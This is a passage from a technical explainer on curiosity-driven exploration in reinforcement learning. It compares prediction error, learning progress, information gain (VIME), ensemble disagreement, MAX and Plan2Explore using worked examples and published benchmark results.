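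A simpler design would keep a copy of the old model and compare its error with the new model's. Hou and colleagues show that this difference can be negative even when the model learned something from the observation, which is why they use an average. They also prove that their reward, multiplied by a constant, is never smaller than the information gained about the model's parameters. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, since the bound allows a large reward with a small gain. The proof assumes independent bell-curve noise of constant size, and they say its robustness without this assumption is hard to analyse.

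In the test with pairs of digits, the learning-progress reward reached zero for both predictable and random pairs after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400. In the meantime, its rewards for the two kinds of pairs differed, so an agent would have favoured the random ones.

Hou and colleagues then tested agents in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, averaging the results over ten runs. The learning-progress agent visited 1,434 places when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. It beat every other method in both cases. In the maze without noise, EDT, a method that rewards distance from the states already visited in an episode, was slightly ahead with 1,276. The learning-progress agent visited about 1,269 places there, judging by its reported average of 1,348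 over all three mazes. The most likely reason it explored more with the flickering wall than without it is variation between runs.

The results are more mixed in MountainCar, where a simulated car moves in a valley. The researchers divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive a random observation instead.

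| Source of the intrinsic reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with agent-triggered noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but three other methods reached about 90% without noise, compared with its 76.5%. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because the results are averages of five runs, with a reported spread of ±14.6 points for learning progress and ±5.0 for the ensemble. The agent that subtracted estimated noise did badly in both versions, so its success in grid worlds did not carry over to this task.

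In the Atari tests, which included a task reward, learning progress came first in four of six comparisons. Adding random photographs to Space Invaders reduced its score by 3.9%, while the method that scored best without them lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took at least 40 million.

Rewarding learning progress can also fail. Suppose a puzzle in the maze is too hard for the current model but would become learnable after a few simpler rooms. Until then, more attempts bring no improvement, so the reward is zero, as it is at the television. The robot has no reason to return to the puzzle unless it happens to try it again. A reward for prediction error would have kept it there, whether or not staying helped.

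### Do people watch the television?

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether random events attract people in the same way. In the experiment, 63 participants navigated a network of images by clicking one of three disks below each image. They had to find a goal image five times, and the three goal images were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

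One image on the way to the goals had a disk that led to a region of 50 other images, which contained no money. There, two of the disks led to another of the 50 images at random and the third led back out. Participants could expect to reach only one of the three goals, because reaching the other two was extremely unlikely. The value of the goal they could reach varied between participants, so some had a reason to keep looking for a better one and others had already found the best.

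The analysis covered 57 people. Those who had found only 2 francs searched longest and spent the most time in the random region, and their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some of those who had already found 4 francs also kept visiting the region, although they had nothing more to win.

Poor memory does not explain this. When participants drew a map afterwards, each link on the path from the trap images to the last image before the goals was correct on at least 75% of the maps, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the entire path correctly. Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that a drive for novelty fits the choices better than a drive for surprise or information gain. Simulated agents rewarded for information gain are no longer drawn to the region once they have nothing more to learn there.

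The comparison with a noisy television is imperfect because nobody had told the 2-franc group that the random region was empty, so they had reason to look there. Fifty different images also take longer to become familiar than one flickering screen. The 4-franc group is a better test, and only some people in that group kept exploring.

Seeking novelty may still be useful overall. In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in mazes that could contain random rooms, easily entered dead ends and well-connected hubs. Information gain was almost always best for finding every state and for learning an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting all states equally often. Agents that combined the two came close to the best result on all three measures. An attraction to random images could therefore be a side effect of a drive that works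 well in other environments.

### Persistence without learning

A robot at the television could pass the test of persistence. If someone carried it away, it would try to return, by a new route if necessary, because each press there earns it 4 bits. But once it had learned the odds, even a million more presses would not improve its model.

The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues is an exact version of this. An agent that maximises discounted surprisal watches the random display instead of finding out at the start whether the alarm will ever ring. However long the agent watches without hearing the alarm, the alarm could still ring later. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the agent's guess about whether the alarm will ever ring never becomes better than a coin toss.

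Persistent behaviour is therefore not evidence that a curious agent is learning. To find out, a researcher has to test its model's predictions on things that can be predicted, or at least count the places the agent has visited, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues did with the getaway car.

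## How does an agent measure what it has learned about the world?

Information gain, unlike surprisal, depends on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. To calculate it, the agent needs a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every way the world might work. After an observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, giving the *posterior*. The gain is larger the more the posterior differs from the prior, and zero if they are the same.

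### Scoring a change in beliefs

Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, such as the bias of a coin, and h for everything the agent has done and seen so far. The agent takes an action a and observes o. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define the gain as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new:

g = Σ p(θ | h, a, o) log [ p(θ | h, a, o) / p(θ | h) ]

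The sum runs over all possible values of θ, and becomes an integral if θ is continuous. Each value contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, multiplied by the new probability, and the total is never negative.

A gain in information can leave the agent less certain. Suppose the maze robot gives a 10% chance that an unexplored room holds a charger, and then sees a cable that raises the chance to 50%. The information gain is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9), or about 0.74 bits. But the robot's uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. A reward for reducing uncertainty would penalise the robot for seeing the cable, while a reward for information gain would be positive. The two measures agree only on average, over all the observations the robot might have made.

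Before it acts, the agent can calculate that average from its own predictions. Sun and colleagues show that the expected gain equals the *mutual information* between the next observation and θ, which is how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other. The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the factor inside the logarithm also equals p(o | h, a, θ) / p(o | h, a). Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the result as a difference between two entropies:

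expected gain = H(o | h, a) − average over θ of H(o | h, a, θ)

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew θ. A reward for surprisal does not subtract this second term.

### One toss of a coin

A coin of completely unknown bias makes a good test case. Here θ is the probability of heads, and the prior is uniform, so every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After one head, the probability density changes from 1 everywhere to 2θ, which favours coins that often land heads. The gain is

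∫ 2θ ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193 nats

A *nat* is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. By symmetry, a tail gives the same gain as a head, so the expected gain is also 0.193 nats. Subtracting entropies gives the same number, because the agent's total uncertainty about the toss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and an average of 0.5 nats would remain if it knew the bias.

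If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, no toss can change its beliefs. It gains nothing, although every toss still carries 1 bit (0.693 nats) of surprisal. With an unknown coin, the gain shrinks towards zero as the agent collects tosses:

| What the agent knows | Expected surprisal of the next toss | Expected gain from the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bias | 0.693 nats | 0.193 nats |
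| 10 tosses, half of them heads | 0.693 nats | 0.040 nats |
| 100 tosses, half of them heads | 0.693 nats | 0.005 nats |
| The coin is fair | 0.693 nats | 0 |

These results depend on what θ describes. Belikov points out that people also use "information gain" for learning about the current state of the world, rather than the rules by which it works. In that sense, each throw of a fair die gives ln 6 (about 1.79) nats of information, because the agent learns which face came up. Rewarding this kind of information gain brings back the noisy-TV problem.

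The agent's model also limits what it can learn. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the model's predictions depend only on whether the number θ is positive or negative, so the agent can learn only the sign of θ, however many experiments it runs.

### Adding up the gains

A reinforcement-learning algorithm adds up rewards, but Sun and colleagues warn that information gains add up only in expectation. Suppose the unknown coin lands heads and then tails. The head gives 0.193 nats and the tail 0.265, because a tail is more surprising after a head. The agent has collected 0.458 nats in total, yet the divergence from its original beliefs to its final ones is only 0.125 nats, because the tail undid part of what the head suggested.

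Before the second toss, the sums do match in expectation. After a head, the agent expects to gain 0.137 nats from the next toss. Adding the 0.193 nats from the first toss gives 0.330, which is also the expected divergence from the original beliefs after both tosses. An agent that plans ahead can therefore treat expected gains like ordinary rewards, but the total it has collected does not measure how much it now knows.

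Some other measures of belief change give an agent a reason to learn less. Viteri and colleagues compared four rewards for an agent choosing between complete information at once and less information in stages. The absolute and Hellinger rewards, which measure how far the agent's probabilities move at each update, favour less information in stages when there is no discounting or the discount factor is at least 0.9. Information gain and the improvement in the Brier score, a squared measure of forecasting error, favour complete information. All four led the agent to inspect the alarm in the earlier alarm problem, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference.

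### Beliefs about a neural network

The coin has one unknown, but a neural network may have thousands of weights. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would require integrating over every combination of weights, which is generally impossible to compute. VIME, an exploration method by Houthooft and colleagues, uses approximate beliefs instead.

The agent's world model is a *Bayesian neural network*. Each weight has a bell curve instead of a single value, where the mean μ is the best estimate and the spread σ is the uncertainty. To make predictions, the agent draws several sets of weights from these curves. The resulting networks agree on inputs like those in the training data and disagree elsewhere.

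Training adjusts the curves to maximise the *variational lower bound*:

L = average over q of log p(D | θ) − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

Here D is the data, q(θ) is the set of bell curves, p(θ) is the prior and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term is high if networks drawn from the curves predict the data well. The second term penalises curves for moving away from the prior, so they move only as far as the data justify. Maximising L brings the curves as close to the true posterior as their shape allows, with closeness measured by another divergence.

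After each round of experience, the model trains on transitions drawn at random from a pool of recent ones. In most of the tasks, the pool held 100,000 transitions and each round of training used 500 batches of ten.

The system calculates the curiosity reward separately. For every transition, it works out how the curves would change if the model learned from that transition alone. It does this with a single *second-order* step, which uses the curvature of the divergence to decide how far to move each weight. These calculations all start from the same curves, so they can run in parallel.

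For small changes, the part of the gain that comes from shifting the means is approximately

½ λ² Σ σ² s²

where λ is a step size, set to 0.01, and s is how strongly the transition's log-probability depends on a weight's mean. In a model with bell-curve noise, s grows with the prediction error. The gain is therefore large when the model made a large error and was also uncertain about the weights responsible. At a television, the errors stay large, so the reward falls only as training makes the curves narrower.

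### The gain from one weight

For bell curves, the divergence has an exact formula. With one weight, it is

ln(σ_old / σ_new) + [σ_new² + (μ_new − μ_old)²] / (2σ_old²) − ½

Suppose an update moves a weight's mean from 0 to 0.1 and narrows its spread from 0.5 to 0.4. The gain is ln(0.5/0.4) + (0.4² + 0.1²)/(2 × 0.5²) − 0.5 = 0.223 + 0.34 − 0.5, or about 0.063 nats. About 0.043 of this comes from the narrower spread and 0.020 from the new mean. If the spread had been 0.05 before and after the update, the same move would have given 2 nats, because it would have been twice the spread. VIME treats the weights as independent, so it adds up their gains.

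VIME then divides the total by a running average of the median gains in earlier trajectories. If this average is 0.02 nats, a gain of 0.063 becomes a bonus of about 3.2. VIME multiplies the bonus by the weight η and adds the result to the task reward. If η = 0.01, this adds about 0.03.

The division keeps the bonus on a steady scale, but it also stops the typical bonus from fading. If every gain falls to a tenth of its earlier size, the median soon does too, and the bonus returns to its previous level. Houthooft and colleagues argue that only the differences between transitions matter, and that these disappear once the model has learned everything. Until then, the division can magnify small differences caused by noise or approximation errors.

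A constant bonus at each step also changes behaviour unless all episodes have the same length. If a fall ends the episode, a walking robot earns more by staying upright, even when it has nothing left to learn. The way the designer scaled the reward would make such a robot appear to protect its ability to continue.

### Tests on simulated robots

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated control tasks in which they had made the task reward very rare:

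- In MountainCar, the agent received a reward of 1 for driving out of a valley on the right-hand side.
- In CartPoleSwingup, it received a reward of 1 when a hanging pole had swung up to within about 37 degrees of vertical.
- In HalfCheetah, it received a reward of 1 when a two-legged running robot had moved forward by more than five units.

"VIME: Variational Information Maximizing Exploration" compares each method's median results over ten random seeds. An agent that explored only by adding Gaussian noise to its controls almost never reached the goal in any task. An agent with a bonus for the Bayesian network's prediction error also did badly, while the VIME agent reached the goal in most cases. In MountainCar, random control noise kept the car's positions and speeds clustered around the centre, whereas VIME spread them much more widely.

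Only the curiosity bonus and chance could have led an agent to its first task reward, but its behaviour after that reflects both the bonus and the task reward. Information gain did better than prediction error in the comparison, but none of the tasks included an added source of noise like a television, so the results do not test whether VIME escapes the noisy-TV problem in practice.

In SwimmerGather, a harder task, a two-link swimming robot has to collect apples and avoid bombs, which it detects with a laser scanner. It must first learn to swim, which earns no reward by itself. In earlier tests, methods that explored with simple random noise made no progress on this task. With VIME, the robot learned coordinated swimming movements. Houthooft and colleagues call the results "promising", which is a much weaker claim than having solved the task.

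VIME also improved learning in most tasks where rewards were more frequent, and with three learning algorithms. It made little difference in CartPole, where following the task reward already leads to the best policy. Adding random noise to the rewards did not help, as in the Doom test of Pathak and colleagues.

In MountainCar, VIME worked well across a wide range of values for the weight η. A very high weight made the agent explore at the expense of the task, and a very low one made VIME behave like ordinary random exploration.

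Later tests found smaller benefits. In *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*, Barron, Ben Amor and Obst (2018) combined VIME with PPO, a newer learning algorithm, and averaged three runs per task. In a version of Acrobot with rare rewards, PPO alone did not succeed consistently, but PPO with VIME solved the task. PPO solved MountainCar even without a bonus. On a simulated four-legged robot with frequent rewards, VIME made the results slightly worse. The benefit of a curiosity bonus therefore depends partly on how well the underlying algorithm already explores.

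There is also a theoretical reason why a fixed weight can fail. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses agents that repeat the same task over many episodes. After N visits, the error in an agent's estimate of an action's value shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but the information gain shrinks as 1/N. At 100 visits, these are 0.1 and 0.01, leaving constants aside. The bonus can therefore become too small to make the agent retry a good action that looked bad by chance. The paper proves that, if the weight does not grow, such an agent can abandon the best action permanently, and its expected losses then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. A better-calibrated information bonus removes this problem. It still has no advantage over counting visits when the task stays the same, but it does when the reward function changes between episodes. This suggests that general knowledge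 is most valuable to an agent that does not know what it will need to do next.

### What VIME's bonus misses

VIME can calculate information gain only after the agent has taken a step and seen the result. Caron and colleagues note that this makes learning inefficient and the bonus hard to use in planning. For example, a robot facing two unopened doors cannot use the bonus to compare them. Planning methods avoid this problem by estimating the gain before the agent acts.

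The approximate beliefs are another source of error. If a model's predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, the data can determine the sum without determining either weight. Exact beliefs would represent the fact that if one weight is high, the other must be low, but independent bell curves cannot. They have to understate the uncertainty about each weight or overstate the uncertainty about the sum, and the variational bound tends to favour the first error. The bonus may then be too small where the agent still has a lot to learn.

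*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows that the equality between expected gain and mutual information also depends on exact updates. VIME's bonus measures the change in an approximation, so the equality holds only roughly for it.

Caron and colleagues later supplied some of the theory that VIME lacked by proving that the exact information gain falls to zero as data accumulate, provided that the prior does not rule out the true dynamics and some technical conditions hold. The bonus then eventually stops distorting the task. But the proof does not cover VIME's bonus, which divides the gain by a running median.

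Approximate beliefs also take a lot of computation. For a simulated walking robot, Barron and colleagues counted 26,240 multiplications to calculate the variational bound once with the kind of network VIME uses. They reduced this to 14,080 by predicting features that the agent had already learned for estimating future reward. Their version generally performed slightly better than VIME.

### Bits saved by a better explanation

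*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) instead measures learning by how much better the agent can compress its past experience. The agent stores everything it has seen and done, along with a program that compresses this history. When the program improves, the reward is the number of bits saved.

The agent can soon compress a history of darkness almost completely and can never compress a history of white noise, so it has nothing more to gain from either. It earns a reward when it discovers a new regularity. Schmidhuber's example is the law of gravity, a short formula that lets the agent compress many observations of falling objects.

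Houthooft and colleagues connect this reward to information gain. The negative of the variational bound is a *description length*, the total cost of encoding a set of beliefs and encoding the data using those beliefs. In the coin example, encoding one head costs an average of 1 nat with the original uniform beliefs and 0.693 nats with the updated ones, a saving of 0.307 nats.

This saving is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it differs from the information gain of 0.193 nats because the old and new beliefs are swapped. For the single weight above, the swapped divergence is 0.089 nats instead of 0.063. The two divergences are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly, and Houthooft and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in their experiments.

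The connection is exact only for a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly. Such a learner extracts everything from an observation at once, so it can learn more only by observing more. Schmidhuber's agent uses some of its limited computing power to look for patterns in old data. It may find a pattern long after recording the data and receive a reward without doing anything new. Compression progress can therefore reward thinking as well as experimenting, so this agent may have less reason to change its surroundings than one that can learn only from new observations.

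### Rewarding language models for useful questions

When a language model searches for information or asks a series of questions, it often receives only one reward, at the end. That reward does not show which questions helped. Several recent methods therefore reward each turn for how it changes a belief. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) lists CURIO (2025) and ECHO (2026) among these methods.

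*ECHO* (2026) trains a model to choose questions in the Clue Selector Game, where each answer updates the probabilities of a set of candidates. The method credits each question according to how useful its answer is, given the model's current beliefs. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way solved the game about as reliably as frontier models. It also gained more information and solved more games than models trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. Turn-by-turn credit clearly worked here, but in a game where beliefs are easy to represent as probabilities over the candidates.

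Open-ended research has no ready list of candidate answers, so *A²TGPO* (2026) measures how much each tool call changes the model's probability of the correct answer. The paper calls this "information gain", but it differs from the Bayesian quantity because strong evidence for a wrong answer would produce a positive Bayesian gain but a negative reward here. The calculation also requires the correct answer during training, so the reward comes partly from the task and is not purely intrinsic.

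*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also rewards increases in the model's belief in the correct answer, but does not penalise decreases. This avoids punishing a model for a temporary drop, but it can also reward a model that has made no overall progress. If the probability the model assigns to the correct answer falls from 50% to 20% and then returns to 50%, the model earns a reward for the recovery.

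A reward that measures only a model's uncertainty doesn't require the correct answer. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) samples several answers from the model, groups those with the same meaning, and compares the entropy with and without the retrieved documents. If eight answers split evenly into four groups without the documents but all fall into one group with them, the entropy drops by 2 bits. The drop is the same if the documents are misleading and all eight answers are wrong. The measure also penalises evidence that makes the model less certain of a wrong answer.

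Other curiosity bonuses for language models do not measure beliefs about the world. The main bonuses in *CDE* are based on *perplexity*, which is high when the model assigns its own response a low probability, and on the variance among several estimates of the reward the response will earn. Together, these bonuses raised scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by about 3 points over standard training. The model still received a reward for correct answers, and the bonuses encouraged it to try more varied ways of reaching them.

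## How can an agent plan for what it has yet to learn?

An agent can compute VIME's bonus, prediction error and the random network distillation bonus only after it receives the next observation, so none of them can help a robot choose between two unopened doors. The robot has to open one and learn from the reward.

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, call this kind of exploration *reactive*. The reward draws the agent back to something new only after the agent has found it by accident. When the novelty wears off, the policy has to unlearn the habit of returning, a waste of effort they call *over-commitment*. In *active* exploration, the agent uses its world model to work out which actions should lead to something new, and then takes them.

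To plan for what it has yet to learn, an agent needs a measure of novelty that it can calculate without seeing the next observation. Expected information gain is such a measure, but it is too hard to calculate exactly for a large neural network. Most later methods therefore train a handful of ordinary networks and check how much their predictions differ.

### Five predictions instead of one

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five world models on the agent's experience. Pathak's earlier intrinsic curiosity module uses only one. Each of the five starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the data. Their predictions agree where the agent has plenty of experience and tend to differ elsewhere. The intrinsic reward is the variance of these predictions, called *ensemble disagreement*. The idea comes from active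 learning, where a system requests labels for examples on which a committee of classifiers disagrees.

Suppose the robot is considering pushing a door, and each model predicts how far the door will open, from 0 (shut) to 1 (wide open). If the predictions are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their mean is 0.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 0.34. Dividing by four, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 0.085. After many pushes, the predictions might be 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with a variance of 0.00025, which makes the reward 340 times smaller.

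This calculation never uses the door's real movement, so the robot can compare a push with a pull, or one door with another, while standing still.

Pathak and colleagues also tried measuring the variance of the models' errors instead of their predictions, and it worked much worse. If the door opens to 0.5, a model that predicted 0.3 and one that predicted 0.7 have errors of the same size, so the variance of the errors is zero even though the models disagree about what the push does.

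### Why the reward fades at a television

Suppose a television shows a black screen (0) or a white one (1) at random after each press of a button. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, 0.5. Its error never goes away, because the screen is never grey. But all five models approach the same average, so their disagreement does go away. If each model has learned from its own separate set of presses, the expected values are:

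| Presses seen by each model | Squared prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.00025 |

A new television still attracts the robot for a while, since the models have to find the average first.

Pathak and colleagues checked this with the same predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits that Mavor-Parker and colleagues later used. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds of pair, while prediction error stayed higher for the random ones. They also tested both methods in Burda and colleagues' television maze, with a task reward for reaching the goal. The two did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better when the television was present.

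Without any task reward, agents rewarded for disagreement scored as well as agents given earlier curiosity rewards, or slightly better, in most ordinary Atari games. Their advantage was clearer when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action. In that setting, the ensemble also did better than a single network with *dropout*, which takes less computation and estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network.

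The protection is incomplete. In Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test, an agent rewarded for disagreement explored about a third less when it could trigger noise.

The models can also agree and still be wrong. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that keeps playing with a bunch of keys because their movements, though not random, are extremely hard to predict. Five models that are all too weak to predict the keys will settle on similar blurred predictions, so the reward fades as it does at the television, even if a larger model could have learned more.

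### From disagreement to expected information gain

Shyam and colleagues show that an action's expected information gain equals the disagreement among all possible world models, weighted by plausibility. They measure disagreement as the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. As in the coin example, this subtracts aleatoric uncertainty from total uncertainty. Their system, MAX, replaces the set of all possible models with a small ensemble and weights its members equally.

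In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) get from this formula to the simple variance in two more steps. First, they treat every model's prediction as a bell curve of the same fixed width, which makes the average entropy constant, so only the entropy of the combined prediction matters. That entropy has no convenient formula, so they use the variance of the five centres instead, because bell curves with centres far apart overlap less and spread the probability more widely.

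The result is an approximation that can go wrong in several ways. If the agent's beliefs consist of five equally likely models, the most it can learn is which one is right, an information gain of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The variance of the models' predictions has no such limit. Moving five already well-separated predictions ten times farther apart multiplies the variance by 100 but adds almost nothing to the information gain, so an agent rewarded for variance can overvalue places where the predictions differ greatly.

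The fixed width also hides differences in noise. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, prove that, with bell-curve noise, the information gain from one measured quantity is at most

½ ln(1 + model variance / noise variance)

With a disagreement of 0.085 and a noise variance of 0.01, this is 1.13 nats. With a noise variance of 1, it is only 0.04 nats, because a single noisy observation provides little evidence about which model is right. The plain variance is 0.085 in both cases.

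Sekar and colleagues note that where the noise varies from place to place, their reward measures what the agent learns about the average outcome. A screen that flickers between black and white has the same average as one that is always grey, so an agent with this reward has no reason to find out which one it is watching.

MAX avoids some of these problems in principle, because each of its models predicts a width as well as a centre, and its measure of disagreement uses both. But Shyam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with a setting that made the measure rather insensitive to the widths.

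### Looking more than one step ahead

An agent needs to plan beyond its next action if the interesting places are far away. In 2011, Sun and colleagues defined the value of an action as its expected information gain plus the expected value of the best actions that could follow, with the agent's beliefs updated at every imagined step.

This can make it worthwhile to give up some learning now to learn more later. Suppose a half-explored room offers the robot 0.02 nats per move, while an unexplored one offers 0.5 nats but lies behind five moves of familiar corridor. With γ = 0.9, the distant room is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.30 nats. Staying is worth at most 0.20, even if the gains there never shrink, so the robot should leave. With γ = 0.5, the distant room is worth 0.016 and staying up to 0.04, so a robot with the same curiosity but a stronger discount stays, at least until the gains there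 have shrunk.

The exact calculation is usually impossible. With four actions and 16 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of futures the agent must consider by 64, so ten steps produce about 10¹⁸. Sun and colleagues therefore freeze the agent's beliefs while it plans. The agent calculates the expected gain of every action in every state, finds the best policy as if these gains were fixed rewards, takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again. They prove that this shortcut approaches the exact solution as data accumulate, provided the world has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other.

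The shortcut is less reliable early on, when there is most to learn. Suppose the robot can shuttle between two uncertain transitions worth 1 each, or walk along a row of ten different ones worth 0.8 each. If it plans with frozen beliefs, ten moves of shuttling seem worth 10 and the walk 8. But if each visit halves what is left to learn about that transition, shuttling yields only about 3.9. MAX uses the same shortcut, and Shyam and colleagues report that it planned such loops. Replanning limits the harm, because the agent updates its models with new data before it has followed the loop for long.

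MAX applies the idea to neural networks. It trains an exploration policy on imagined experience, with a randomly chosen model predicting each transition. The reward is the disagreement among the models. Shyam and colleagues first tested it on a chain of 50 states in which "left" and "right" were swapped in about half of the states, so that no simple rule led to the far end. MAX tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes. Two reactive methods had tried only 40% after 60 episodes, but they were also built to collect the task reward, which MAX ignored.

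In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to explore a U-shaped maze. This test better isolates the effect of planning, because one of the comparison methods used the same measure of disagreement as MAX but learned only from real experience. After 12,000 steps, MAX had reached the far end, while the reactive methods were about halfway. But none of the methods could use the learned models to carry out tasks in this maze, even with larger models and longer training. Small errors build up over a long imagined route, so a model can be accurate enough to guide exploration but not to plan a long route to a specific destination.

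MAX also solved the classic MountainCar puzzle in its first planned episode, without any task reward. The engine is too weak to drive straight out of the valley, so the car has to roll back and forth to build up speed. Each swing also took the car through unfamiliar combinations of position and speed, so the agent may not have given up any reward on the way, even though its behavior looks like accepting a loss for a later gain.

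### Plan2Explore step by step

MAX worked with short lists of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. Sekar and colleagues built Plan2Explore to work from camera images. It starts with a few random episodes and then repeats this loop:

1. A world model trains on the stored images and actions. It turns each image of 64 × 64 pixels into features and keeps a *latent state*, a compact summary of the current situation that also carries information from earlier images. The model learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, without seeing the next image.
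2. Five small networks train on the same data. Each predicts the next image's features from the latent state and the action.
3. The exploration policy practises in the world model. Starting from situations in the stored data, it chooses actions, the world model predicts the latent states that follow, and the variance of the five predictions provides the reward at each step.
4. A second network, the *value function*, learns to estimate the sum of the later rewards, including those beyond the end of the imagined trajectory. The system then adjusts the policy to increase these estimates.
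5. The agent follows the new policy in the real environment and adds what it sees to the stored data.

The third and fourth steps use Dreamer, an existing method for training a policy inside a world model. The policy trains on latent states, so the system can simulate thousands of trajectories in parallel without generating images.

A distant novelty can influence the policy as soon as the world model can predict a path to it, whereas a purely reactive agent would have to reach it first. However, the five networks do not retrain during an imagined trajectory, so Plan2Explore also plans with frozen beliefs and gives an imagined second visit to a place the same reward as the first.

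After exploration ends, the researchers define a task with a reward formula, such as one point per step for running at full speed. The system uses the formula to label the stored experience and trains a small network to predict the reward from latent states. It then trains a new policy in the same world model, with the task reward in place of disagreement. In the *zero-shot* test, this policy has to perform the task without further practice in the real environment.

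### Results on 20 control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that have to balance, run, reach for targets and so on. The maximum score is 1,000. The agents saw only images and explored for 3.5 million simulation steps. Dreamer, which received the reward of the task throughout the same number of steps, served as an approximate upper limit. Each result comes from three runs:

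| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity (prediction error) | Random exploration | Dreamer (trained on the task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Walker Stand | 331 | 459 | 302 | 656 |
| Reacher Hard | 67 | 124 | 4 | 438 |
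| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |

Plan2Explore averaged 564 without a task reward, about 81% of Dreamer's average with one. It scored higher than Dreamer on two tasks, Hopper Hop and Finger Spin.

Plan2Explore's lead over curiosity is less secure than it looks from the averages. It scored higher in 12 of the 20 tasks and lower in the other eight. Pendulum Swingup alone accounts for about half of the difference between the averages. With three runs per task, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

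Some of the failures were large. A four-legged body trained with Dreamer walked well, scoring 921, while Plan2Explore scored 183, half the score of the curiosity agent. This may be because a four-legged body can tumble and flail in countless ways. Each is something to learn about, and the reward does not favour the few that are useful for walking. In four tasks, including all three in which a finger has to turn an object, even random exploration did better than Plan2Explore.

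The comparison with curiosity reveals little about planning, because Sekar and colleagues gave the curiosity agent the same kind of world model and also trained it in imagination, using a network that predicted its reward. They tested planning with a retrospective version of Plan2Explore, which used disagreement but could plan only one step beyond situations it had already experienced. On the eight tasks where they ran this version, it averaged 227, compared with 637 for the full system and 218 for random exploration. Without planning further ahead, the disagreement reward was hardly better than random movement. In Cheetah Run, the score fell from 784 with the full system to 9 with the retrospective version.

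MAX averaged only 172 on these eight tasks. It was not designed for images, and Sekar and colleagues had to adapt it, so this score is weak evidence against the original method.

In further tests, Plan2Explore explored for a million steps and then trained with the task reward for 150,000. It averaged 644 on the eight tasks, while Dreamer, which trained with the task reward for all 1.15 million steps, averaged 700. In Hopper Hop, however, Plan2Explore scored 307 and Dreamer 163, which suggests that a task reward can narrow an agent's experience too early.

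Another test shows this narrowing more directly. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer only to make the cheetah, a two-legged running body, run forward. They then used its world model to train new policies to run backward, flip forward and flip backward. The new policies did about as badly as policies based on random data, while Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. Dreamer's model was accurate only for the movements that had earned points.

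These results show that an agent can learn a broadly useful world model by planning to reach states where its models' predictions disagree. The tasks did not test whether Plan2Explore resists noise in practice, because none of them contained a source of random noise like a noisy television.

### Optimistic plans

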